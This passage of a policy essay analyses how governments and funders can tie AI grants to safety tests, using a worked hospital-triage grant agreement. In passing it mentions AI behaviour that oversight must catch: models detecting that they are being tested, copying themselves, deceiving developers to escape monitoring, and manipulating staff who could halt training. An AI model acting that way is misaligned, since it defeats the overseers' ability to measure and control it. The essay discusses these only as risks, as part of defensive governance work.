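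The formula is better at showing which way to adjust a payment than at setting its size. The ministry would struggle to estimate a laboratory's dislike of risk, and the formula assumes that pay rises steadily with the measured result. A milestone set at 95% pays nothing at 94% and the full amount at 95%, so a small error in the test can decide whether the laboratory is paid at all.

### Work that the test misses

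Strong rewards can work very well when the measure covers most of the job. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences cites a car-glass company that switched from fixed wages to payment per piece. Output per worker rose by 44%. About half of the increase came from the average worker producing more, and the rest came from the company attracting more productive people.

Opponents of paying teachers by their pupils' test scores feared that teachers would neglect curiosity and writing, which the tests did not cover. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the opponents can be right even if the tests are perfectly accurate.

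Suppose ten people at our laboratory divide their time between improving a test score and searching for unknown faults, which nobody can measure. They care about their work and will do both for a fixed salary. The public needs both, so suppose their work is worth $100,000 times the number of people on one task times the number on the other. With five on each, it is worth $2.5 million.

If the ministry now rewards the test score, staff earn extra money for time spent on the score but not for time spent searching. If they find both tasks equally tiring, all ten move to the score and the value falls to zero. A bigger reward might make them work longer hours, but the value would still be zero, so the ministry does best by not rewarding the score.

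Most cases are less extreme. Suppose the two tasks are equally costly. For each extra unit of measured work, the laboratory drops *d* units of unmeasured work, and each of those is worth *v* times as much to the public as a unit of measured work. Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula then becomes:

share = (1 − *dv*) / (1 + *rc*σ²(1 − *d*²))

The table keeps *rc*σ² at 1, the value at which a single task would earn a share of one half.

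| Effect of one extra unit of measured work | Value of unmeasured work (*v*) | Best share |
|---|---|---|
| Adds half a unit of unmeasured work | 1 | 86% |
| No effect on unmeasured work | 1 | 50% |
| Displaces half a unit of unmeasured work | 1 | 29% |
| Displaces half a unit of unmeasured work | 3 | None |

The first row might describe a laboratory that builds better activity logs to pass a test and then uses them to find other faults. The last row might describe a laboratory that takes its best people off the search for unknown faults. Before setting the reward, the ministry should ask what the staff would otherwise be doing.

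The ministry can also divide the work. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that an employer should give the easily measured tasks to one person, with strong incentives, and the rest to someone else. The ministry could pay one team for each fault it repairs and pay another a fixed fee to look for new ones. Or it could replace the reward with a rule, such as one barring the laboratory from moving the second team to commercial work.

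Weak incentives have a cost too, since recipients may ignore them. Medicare's 1% penalty had little measurable effect on hospitals that received it.

### A European prize for safer models

*Safe AI Made in the EU* (Rehse, Valet and Walter, 2024), from the ZEW economic research centre in Mannheim, proposes paying AI developers directly for safety. It argues that developers keep much of the profit from more capable models but bear only a fraction of the cost when those models do harm, so they spend too little on safety.

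Under the plan, the EU would set a series of safety milestones and pay a fixed reward to the first developer to reach each one. Other developers could still compete for the next milestone, and rewards would rise as the milestones became harder. One milestone might require a model to get its facts right whenever a user asks it to. Developers can already predict roughly how much a model will improve with more data and computing power, which helps them raise money. Rehse and colleagues hope the rewards would lead developers to find an equally predictable way to increase safety by spending more.

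To measure safety, testers with different methods would try to make each model misbehave, and others would check the results. A model that never answers would pass every such test, so the EU would also measure usefulness. The plan sets no minimum for usefulness, but one would make sense. A developer would earn nothing for a safe model below the minimum and nothing extra for exceeding it, so it could not earn more by giving up safety for usefulness above the minimum.

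Rehse and colleagues say that imperfect measures are good enough if they are hard to game, because such measures have already guided billions in investment. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because investors can consider a model's sales and customers alongside its test scores, and they don't have to invest when a score passes a threshold. The EU would have promised to pay at that threshold, which gives developers much more reason to work on the score itself.

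Paying only the first developer to pass a test makes errors more likely. Suppose ten developers enter models that are not good enough, and the test passes each by mistake 5% of the time. The chance that at least one passes is 40%. If each developer can try four times, the chance rises to 87%. Requiring the winner to pass a second, independent test would cut those figures to about 2.5% and 10%.

Rehse and colleagues also advise the EU to set rewards on the high side if in doubt. This is sensible if the main danger is that nobody enters, but a larger reward also draws more staff away from work the test doesn't measure. Their claim is most convincing for a modest reward and a narrow result, such as factual accuracy, where a checker can look up the answer. A large prize for general "safety" would need a far better measure.

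### Public rankings and the size of the reward

Rehse and colleagues suggest measuring usefulness with public rankings such as Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. They thought this would be difficult to game. In April 2025, however, Meta entered an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick tuned for conversation. It came second, but the version Meta released to the public ranked far lower. Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* reported that Meta had privately tested 27 versions before the launch, and that developers could choose which results to publish. The ranking's operators disputed parts of the study.

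Choosing the best of many results inflates a score even if nobody tunes a model for the ranking. If 27 versions are equally good and each rating is typically wrong by 10 points, the top-rated one will look about 20 points better than it is. The EU could avoid this by testing only the released version and counting every attempt.

A ranking is also a poor minimum because a model that stays equally useful will fall as its rivals improve. For the hospital system, it would be better to pair the 95% target with a limit on false alarms, which would stop the laboratory from passing by marking everyone as urgent.

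To set each reward, the EU would ask some registered developers to name the smallest reward they would compete for. If five answered €6 million, €8 million, €10 million, €15 million and €30 million, a reward of €10 million would attract three of them. To encourage honest answers, the EU would also ask what they would pay for a batch of GPUs. It would then sell each developer a batch at the price named by another developer that wanted a similar reward. Rehse and colleagues assume that developers with more expensive plans also value GPUs more.

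Suppose a developer needs €10 million and values the GPUs at €1 million. If it claims to need €20 million, the EU might match it with another developer that would pay €1.8 million, and the first developer would overpay by €800,000. If it claims to need only €5 million, it might get the same GPUs for €600,000. The method as described therefore gives developers a reason to understate what they need.

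With few developers, a developer could also profit by exaggerating. If exaggerating raised the reward by €5 million and the developer had a one-in-five chance of winning, it would gain €1 million on average, more than the €800,000 it lost on the GPUs. Rehse and colleagues recognise that developers might collude or misunderstand the method, and they want only a rough estimate. The EU should treat the answers only as rough estimates.

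### Requiring an evaluation instead of a score

A funder can also pay for an evaluation regardless of its result. In *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026) want development agencies and foundations to require independent evaluations of the AI systems they fund in Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean and much of Asia. They found fewer than twenty published independent audits and assessments of working systems in these regions over ten years, compared with 234 known public-sector algorithms in Latin America alone. They say no major funder of important AI systems in these regions makes independent evaluation a condition of funding.

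A funder can easily check whether an outsider has examined a system and published a report. Because this measure has so little noise, the funder can make a large payment depend on it. Such reports can also correct misleading claims. Galdon Clavell and Magaard found that some performance claims no longer hold once an evaluator considers how common the condition is among the people the system will assess.

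Suppose the hospital system flags 95% of urgent patients and wrongly flags 10% of the others. If half the patients in the test records are urgent, about 90% of the patients it flags are urgent. On a ward where only 5% of patients are urgent, that falls to about a third, and nurses may start to ignore its warnings.

The payment condition should require publishing the evaluation as well as completing it. In 2020 Eticas, which published the paper, finished auditing a system that scored 3.9 million children in a Latin American country for welfare risks. Eticas found that in practice the system detected poverty, but the report was never published.

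Paying for any completed evaluation has the teacher problem again, because the funder can count reports more easily than it can judge how careful the evaluators were. The funder should therefore choose the evaluator and agree what the work will cover. Eticas carries out such audits and would benefit from more demand, but that does not weaken its point about how few exist.

### Automatic funding gates

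*We Don't Need Better Grant Officers; We Need Better Gates*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes taking people out of the decision. A third party would hold the money until a laboratory proved cryptographically how it was using its chips. Secure hardware would monitor the AI system for forbidden actions, such as trying to copy itself, and any breach would stop the funding within milliseconds.

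A gate like this would need an extremely low error rate. If the monitor made 1,000 checks a day and gave a false alarm once in every 100,000 checks, the laboratory would have a 97% chance of at least one false alarm within a year. Each false alarm would cut off the laboratory's money when it had done nothing wrong.

Stopping payments quickly would also achieve little, because a laboratory that has already received this quarter's tranche can keep running its computers for weeks after the funding stops. An AI system that is copying itself needs to be stopped within milliseconds, but a person can check the alarm before the funder withholds money.

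A reply on the forum objects that the gate would not affect the leading developers, because they pay for their own safety work from revenue, while charitable money for AI safety mostly goes to universities, nonprofits and small research teams. According to the reply, checks on computing use are more promising as a tool for government regulation. Such checks might also suit public programmes that supply the computing, as South Korea's does, because the funder can already see some of what happens on its chips. But a record of how a laboratory used its chips does not show whether the resulting model is safe.

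IFP, a US think tank, recommends prize competitions for better ways to verify what AI developers are doing. Charities would fund the prizes, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation would run the competitions. Better verification is easier to reward than safety, because judges can hide known violations in a test and count how many each tool finds. A tool that worked well would let funders tie more money to later milestones.

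### Limits on risk and shares of computing power

A government could instead set a limit on risk. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a regulator that promises to keep the monthly chance of an AI catastrophe below a ceiling close to 1%, and not to delay any advance in AI by more than a year.

The numbers come from a scenario based on the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, not from measured risks. Without protection, the final model would be about 57 times too dangerous, so safety research would have to halve the danger almost six times. At 2.9 months per halving, that would take about 17 months, well within the 30 months that the second promise allows for development. If safety research were half as productive, it would take about 34 months, and the regulator would have to break one of its promises. Nobody has measured how long safety research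 takes to halve the danger.

Outside assessors would also have to estimate the danger, and they could learn little from a safe year, as with rare laboratory accidents. A developer with a 2% chance of catastrophe each month, twice the ceiling, would still have a 78% chance of getting through a year without one.

Computing power is easier to measure. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, examines what would happen if a developer moved some computing power from customers to safety research, with an emphasis on early work. In the baseline scenario, customers lose services worth 11.5% of what they would otherwise receive during the period, and the shift cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. If the chance starts at 25%, it falls to 14%. These results also depend on how much protection safety research provides.

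A rule based on the share of computing used for safety research replaces an unreliable measure of danger with a more reliable measure of effort, but developers could relabel ordinary research as safety research. Gan notes that the two are hard to tell apart and that real safety work can also make models more capable.

A laboratory might also use public money to replace its own spending on safety. Suppose it uses five units of computing on safety and the ministry gives it five more for the same purpose. The laboratory could use the public units for safety, move its own five to a commercial product, and do no more safety work than before. Gan quotes a filing in which Anthropic describes its computing as "a single, fungible pool". To get the additional safety work, the ministry would have to require ten units in total and be able to inspect all ten.

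### A milestone that nobody could define

When no test is good enough, a contract can leave the decision to a panel of experts. Microsoft and OpenAI tried this for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI's charter defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". For years, their agreement would have ended Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI.

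Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, follows the changes to the clause. In December 2024 The Information reported that the two companies had agreed in 2023 that OpenAI would achieve AGI when its systems could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Profit is easier to measure than intelligence, but a system could earn that much by doing one job extremely well. People could also disagree about whether a system that had not yet earned the money could do so.

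In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft added a requirement that a panel of independent experts verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel did so, so a single verdict could be worth a great deal of money. OpenAI stood to gain from an early verdict and would also start the verification process.

The same agreement also reduced how much depended on the panel. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, even after AGI. Its rights to confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or after 2030, whichever came first, so a slow panel could not extend them past 2030.

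In February 2026 the companies said the definition and the process had not changed. Two months later they replaced the revenue arrangement. OpenAI (2026) said it will now pay Microsoft through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. Microsoft keeps its licence through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. The announcement does not mention AGI or the panel. Willison and Directions on Microsoft (2026), which analyses the company, take the announcement to mean the AGI clause is gone.

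Willison's history records no ruling by the panel, so there is no evidence of how well it would have judged. The companies had other reasons to renegotiate, including OpenAI's wish to sell through other cloud providers. Still, they agreed on dates and a cap, which are much easier to enforce than a ruling on whether AGI has been achieved.

A ministry could ask a panel whether nurses using the hospital system in a trial missed fewer urgent patients than nurses working alone, and whether the experts found any serious fault that the laboratory had not repaired. These questions are easier to answer than whether the system is safe. The ministry could pay most of the laboratory's costs whatever the panel decides, and make a smaller payment depend on the verdict.

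## A worked grant agreement for a public AI project

Suppose our ministry wants a version of the hospital system that every hospital in the country can use, and offers a laboratory $100 million over five years to build it. The project has a 30% chance of producing something worth $250 million, as in the earlier example with a perfect test. This agreement is hypothetical, and a real ministry would have to choose its own figures.

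### The payments

| When | Amount | What the laboratory must do first |
|---|---|---|
| Signing | $20 million | Meet the entry conditions on security and access |
| End of year 1 | $25 million | Pass two different tests with a prototype |
| End of year 2 | $25 million | Pass a trial in three hospitals, where nurses check every decision |
| End of year 3 | $20 million | Pass a trial in 30 hospitals |
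| End of year 5 | $10 million (the holdback) | Report and repair every serious fault that appears in ordinary use |

Before it signs, the ministry hires specialists to try to steal the model's weights, and the laboratory repairs any serious weakness they find. The laboratory also promises the verifier 20 working days of access to each version of the system, including its written reasoning and records of past incidents. The verifier may publish its question, method and verdict without the laboratory's consent.

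The first $20 million pays for staff, computing and the prototype, and the laboratory keeps it even if the prototype fails. Running costs account for 80% of each later tranche. The laboratory receives this 80% if the system meets the minimum standard of flagging at least 90% of urgent patients and wrongly flagging no more than 10% of the others.

The remaining 20% is graded. In the second tranche it is $5 million, and the laboratory earns $1 million for each percentage point it scores above 90%, up to 95%. With 2,000 urgent patients in the test, the score will typically be off by about half a point. If the $5 million depended on reaching 95%, a system whose true rate was exactly 95% would lose it about half the time. Under graded payment, a score half a point too low costs the laboratory $500,000. The 90% minimum is still all-or-nothing, so the ministry should set it well below what a competent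 laboratory expects to achieve.

In total, $14 million depends on the graded scores and $10 million on the holdback. The ministry limits these sums to about a quarter of the grant because a larger reward for a weak measure would draw staff away from work that the tests miss.

Some safety work, such as the search for unknown faults, does not belong under this agreement and would need its own grant. Kraprayoon (2025), in *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies*, advises US agencies to match the funding method to the maturity of the technology. Fast grants suit fundamental research, while advance commitments to buy a product suit work with well-defined technical milestones, such as building secure computing clusters for training large models.

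### Tests the laboratory has not seen

The ministry chooses the verifier and pays it a fixed fee. For each test, the verifier collects recent patient records from hospitals that have never shared data with the laboratory. It tells the laboratory the system's score and the general kinds of mistake the system made, but not which patients the system got wrong, because the laboratory could use those answers to fit the next version to the test. The verifier uses each set of records only once.

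Keeping the test records secret doesn't prevent a model from detecting that it is being tested. So during the hospital trials, the verifier also scores the system on real patients, and the lower of the two scores sets the payment. If the system flags 95% of urgent patients in the secret records but only 91% on the wards, the laboratory earns $1 million of the graded $5 million. The prototype can't be checked this way because no hospital has used it, so the first decision to continue depends on the weakest evidence.

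### What an imperfect test is worth

Suppose the prototype test passes 25% of bad projects, which would never produce anything of value, and fails 10% of good ones. For simplicity, suppose also that the ministry spends the remaining $80 million if a project passes and stops if it fails, although the later trials would give it more chances to stop.

| Project | Verdict | Probability | Gain or loss | Contribution to the average |
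|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Pass | 30% × 90% = 27% | +$150 million | +$40.5 million |
| Good | Fail | 30% × 10% = 3% | −$20 million | −$0.6 million |
| Bad | Pass | 70% × 25% = 17.5% | −$100 million | −$17.5 million |
| Bad | Fail | 70% × 75% = 52.5% | −$20 million | −$10.5 million |
| **Total** | | **100%** | | **+$11.9 million** |

A perfect test would have made the project worth $31 million, so the test's errors cost $19.1 million. False passes account for $14 million of that, because in 17.5% of cases the ministry spends $80 million it should have kept. False fails account for the other $5.1 million. They are much rarer, but in each one the ministry gives up a gain of $150 million and wastes the first $20 million.

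If the false-pass rate is *f* and the other figures stay the same, the average value in millions of dollars is:

40.5 − 0.6 − 70*f* − 14(1 − *f*) = 25.9 − 56*f*

This reaches zero when *f* is about 46%, so a test that passes nearly half of all bad projects is no better for the ministry than not funding the project.

The calculation so far counts only the money a false pass wastes, but a bad system could also hurt patients once hospitals use it. At a false-pass rate of 25%, if each false pass causes harm worth *H*, the project's average value falls by 17.5% of *H*. That value reaches zero when *H* is $68 million ($11.9 million ÷ 0.175). If a system could do more harm than that, the ministry needs a better test before it spends the $80 million.

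The agreement requires two tests for this reason. If their errors are independent, a bad project passes both only 6.25% of the time (25% × 25%). A good project passes both 81% of the time (90% × 90%). The average value in millions is then:

(0.3 × 0.81 × 150) − (0.3 × 0.19 × 20) − (0.7 × 0.0625 × 100) − (0.7 × 0.9375 × 20) = 17.8

The second test adds $5.9 million in value, so it is worth buying if it costs less than that. With it, the project can bear about $407 million of harm per false pass, up from $68 million.

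If the two tests always make the same mistakes, the second adds no information and the ministry has wasted the money it spent on it. Two teams that both test on old patient records might well make the same mistakes, so the second test should use a different method, such as having nurses use the prototype in a simulated ward while a red team feeds it incomplete or misleading data.

If the ministry ran the second test a year later, after spending another $25 million, the average value would fall from $17.8 million to $13.9 million.

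All of this assumes the ministry knows the error rates. It could estimate the false-pass rate by planting faults in some systems and submitting them to the verifier. If 5 of 20 passed, the estimate would be 25%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 49%, a range that includes the break-even point. If 25 of 100 passed, the range would narrow to between 17% and 35%. Building 100 convincing faulty systems would be expensive for one grant, so it makes more sense for a verifier that tests many laboratories.

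### Appeals, late verdicts and outdated tests

Laboratories that fail a test will often ask to retake it. If the ministry used a single test and let any project that failed try once more, a bad project would pass about 44% of the time, and the average value would fall from $11.9 million to $6 million. With three attempts, the ministry would lose $1.4 million on average, even if the extra tests were free.

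The agreement allows an appeal only if something went wrong with the test, such as the verifier running an old version of the software. The laboratory has 15 working days to appeal to three experts with no ties to either side, and they have 30 days to rule. They can order a new test only if they find an error that could have changed the result. The laboratory can also ask for a new test after repairing its system, but it must show what it changed.

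If a new version fails, hospitals return to the last approved one. Until the verifier approves a first version, nurses go on assessing patients as they do now. The ministry pays half of the running costs for up to six months while the laboratory makes repairs. Running costs are $20 million a year, so this comes to at most $5 million, which the ministry deducts from the next tranche. If the system has not passed within those six months, the grant ends. The ministry makes the same half payments if the verifier takes longer than 60 days. The system is switched off completely only for a fault that could do very great harm, such as exposing every patient's records.

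Each year the verifier also runs the test on an AI model that anyone can obtain. If that model scores within two points of the 95% target, a pass no longer shows that the grant has achieved much, and the verifier must propose a harder test. The new test takes effect after at least six months. Before then, the verifier runs the last approved version of the funded system on both tests. If that version scores 95% on the old test and 82% on the new one, the target for full payment on the new test starts at 82%. The ministry can raise the target later, but it must give a year's notice. South Korea's competition did not link its two rounds in this way.

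If the laboratory and the ministry disagree about the new test and the appeal panel has not ruled in time, payment of the laboratory's running costs still depends on the old test. The graded money, however, goes into the holdback until the panel rules.

The ministry's power to sign new agreements expires after six years unless the legislature renews it. By then, legislators will know whether the first laboratory earned its holdback. They will also have a public record of every verdict, waiver and appeal, and of every serious fault that hospitals found after a pass. If the legislature does not renew the power, existing agreements continue with their tests unchanged, so nobody can bargain for weaker tests by threatening to end them.

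### What existing laws could supply

Some AI developers must already report serious incidents to US state governments. The reporting deadlines come from California's law (as published on the legal database Counsel Stack), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
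|---|---|---|---|
| Time to report a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Time if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| First yearly summary of incidents | January 2027 | January 2028 | January 2029 |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | From January 2028 |

These reports would be less useful to our ministry than they sound. The New York and Illinois laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. If an H100 chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, a training run of that size takes about 70 million chip-hours, or $140 million at $2 an hour, which is more than the whole grant. The laboratory would more likely adapt a model from a large developer, and the reports would then mostly concern that developer.

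The two laws also define a critical safety incident narrowly. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" also counts, but the term means a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring can count even if no one is hurt, if it happens outside a test and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. If a hospital system missed one urgent patient in five, or leaked every patient's records, that would probably not count.

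All three states exempt the incident reports from public-records requests. Officials may pass them to some other government bodies but do not have to, and the yearly summaries are anonymised, so a funder cannot use them to judge a particular recipient. The agreement therefore requires the laboratory to send the ministry a copy of every report on the day of filing. The agreement also has its own, broader list of reportable faults. If the laboratory licensed a model from someone else, it would have to obtain the same promise from the developer.

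Illinois will go further by requiring independent audits of frontier developers, which Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes as the first such requirement in any state. From 2028, each developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must hire an auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer cannot make the fee depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, though the developer may forbid copying or require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises. The developer must publish a redacted version of the audit report within 30 days of receiving the report.

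The ministry would learn from such an audit whether a developer follows the law and its own safety plan, and how good its internal controls are. A developer with an undemanding plan could pass easily. The audit could therefore replace part of the entry check on governance, but not the tests of the hospital system.

The US government also tests some models before release. An executive order of June 2, 2026, directed officials to create a classified test of models' hacking abilities and a voluntary framework for early access. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* says that developers may give the government up to 30 days with a model before releasing it to trusted partners, and that the order does not authorise compulsory licensing. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, according to Morrison Foerster's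 *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. The government may share its assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

A funder cannot yet tell what one of these assessments means. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that officials finished the framework in August but did not release it. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, pointed out that it was still unclear in October which models the framework covered and who had access to it. The administration then declined to produce key documents despite an agreement with a nonprofit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that people should not have to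 accept high-stakes AI outputs purely on "institutional faith". A ministry would be relying on such faith if it paid because a model had passed a secret test.

The tests could still provide a warning, so the agreement could require the laboratory to disclose any serious weakness the government had found in the underlying model, as far as secrecy law allows. But a good result on a hacking test would be little evidence that the system recognises urgent patients.

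### Objections to the agreement

The largest AI developers could ignore a grant of this size. The $24 million that depends on results over five years is less than 1% of the income of a company with $500 million in annual revenue, and the leading developers earn far more than that. Hospitals barely improved when Medicare penalized them by a similar share of their income. The agreement therefore suits a laboratory that gets most of its money from the ministry.

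A ministry can offer large companies things that are harder to buy, such as access to patient records or a contract to supply every public hospital. Kraprayoon proposes a similar exchange, in which companies give a public research consortium access to their models and some computing time in return for help from government-funded researchers and early access to the results. None of this affects companies that don't apply, so rules for them have to come from legislation. The New York law's maximum fines, $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, are also small for large companies.

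Tying money to safety may also encourage the laboratory to hide problems, so the holdback clause penalizes concealment. A laboratory that reports a serious fault within 24 hours and repairs it loses at most $1 million of the holdback, while one caught concealing the fault loses all $10 million. If it cared only about this money, it would conceal the fault only when the chance of discovery was below 10%.

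Managers may still be overconfident about their chances, so the agreement gives staff a way to raise concerns. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, recommends a model from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. An employee who disagrees with a safety decision can take the case to a three-person panel, ideally with technical experts from outside that employee's chain of command. Someone else can present the case to keep the employee anonymous, and the employee can appeal the result. US whistleblower law protects contractors who report a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, but that may be hard to prove for an AI system whose risks are uncertain, so the agreement protects anyone who reasonably believes the danger exists. These measures don't address faults that nobody in the laboratory has noticed.

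Small teams have a stronger complaint about the cost of the conditions. Suppose security and support for the verifier cost $1.5 million a year. Over five years that is 7.5% of this grant, but over three years it would be 75% of the original $6 million grant. The ministry helps by paying the specialists and the verifier itself, and it could let small laboratories use a secure computing centre it already runs. It should still use a much shorter agreement for small grants.

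Exempting all small teams would be simpler but riskier. New York's law exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state when they do academic research on AI. The California Legislature found in *California SB 53* (2025) that smaller companies' models may also pose significant catastrophic risk in the future. The entry conditions should therefore depend on what a model could do if someone stole or misused it, rather than the size of the team that built it. A small team with a dangerous model would then face the full cost, and the ministry would have to pay for it or turn the project down.

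A verifier may become too friendly with the laboratory. The agreement guards against this more strictly than the Illinois law, which lets the developer choose its own auditor. The ministry appoints the verifier for a single five-year term and bars it from working for the laboratory for two years afterwards. Testing the verifier on systems with planted faults would also show whether it had become lenient. But the ministry also wants its project to succeed, and could choose a verifier that it expects to be lenient. Parliament's auditors could make the appointment instead, but they would still have to choose from the few people who understand the technology, who often know each other.

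Finally, safety tests could delay careful laboratories while less careful rivals go ahead. In June 2026, under government pressure, OpenAI agreed to release its GPT-5.6 models at first only to organisations the government had vetted. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) argues that such limits could slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors. OpenAI said it did not think this kind of process "should become the long-term default".

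The agreement limits the delay by letting the laboratory continue its research during each test, so only the use of new versions in hospitals has to wait. If all work had to stop for 60 days after each of the first three years, the project would lose about six months. The ministry could also require every hospital system it buys to pass the same tests, so that a rival would gain nothing by skipping them.

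That works because the ministry is a large customer for hospital software. It would have much less influence over a foreign rival building a general-purpose frontier model, and no clause in a domestic grant can make that rival wait. How much this matters depends on how close the rival is and how harmful an untested model would be, and RANE's argument doesn't settle either question.

### If the government ran the project itself

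If a government built a very powerful AI system itself, it would have no outside recipient to withhold a payment from. Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the US government should take over the development of AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, but considers what such a project would need. Its leaders would have to be able to stop, even if that meant giving up on building such AI quickly.

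The project would first define thresholds at which work must stop, such as a model's ability to guide an amateur through making and using a biological weapon. Staff would have to report weaker signs of danger well before the model reached that point. The project would also have checkpoints before and after the main training run, before staff used the model internally, and whenever they gave it more access to data, computers or other systems.

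At each checkpoint, the technical team would present a safety case to a board of civilian experts, and work could continue only if a supermajority agreed. Otherwise, under this reversion rule, the project would stay at its last approved stage. Congress would have to give the board this power by law, because an advisory board could be ignored.

Suppose the board has five members, and each would wrongly approve an unsafe step 25% of the time. If their errors are independent, an unsafe step would pass about 10% of the time when three votes are enough, but only 1.6% of the time when four are required. If each member also wrongly rejects a safe step 10% of the time, requiring four votes blocks about 8% of safe steps, compared with 1% when three are enough. As with the two tests, the benefit shrinks if the members tend to make the same mistakes.

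Danger could also appear between checkpoints. Hastings-Woodhouse would therefore let even junior technical staff halt a training run immediately, through a designated colleague who has no contact with the model, so that it cannot manipulate them. The person who asked for the halt might have to justify it in writing within an hour, and a longer pause would need approval from more senior people. The president could also order a halt. A saboteur could disrupt the project this way, but only briefly unless others agreed.

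One team would estimate the risk at each checkpoint and different people would decide what to do about it, because anyone who wanted to continue could persuade themselves that the risk was lower than it was. Auditors with technical expertise would check whether the project followed its own rules.

Hastings-Woodhouse expects pauses will probably be necessary, because nobody can yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than today's. The consequences of stopping therefore matter a great deal. Like the officials who kept the Sentinel missile program going, the project's leaders might see no acceptable alternative to continuing if they believed a rival country was about to overtake them.

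The government could make a pause easier by funding safety research, security and salaries separately from large training runs, so that a vote to stop training would not put the whole staff out of work. Hastings-Woodhouse also wants a separate project, perhaps in an Energy Department laboratory, to develop ways of checking whether other countries have stopped. These might include detecting undeclared data centres or monitoring their energy use. Without such checks, even a government that thought its own model was too dangerous might continue because it could not tell whether its rivals had paused.
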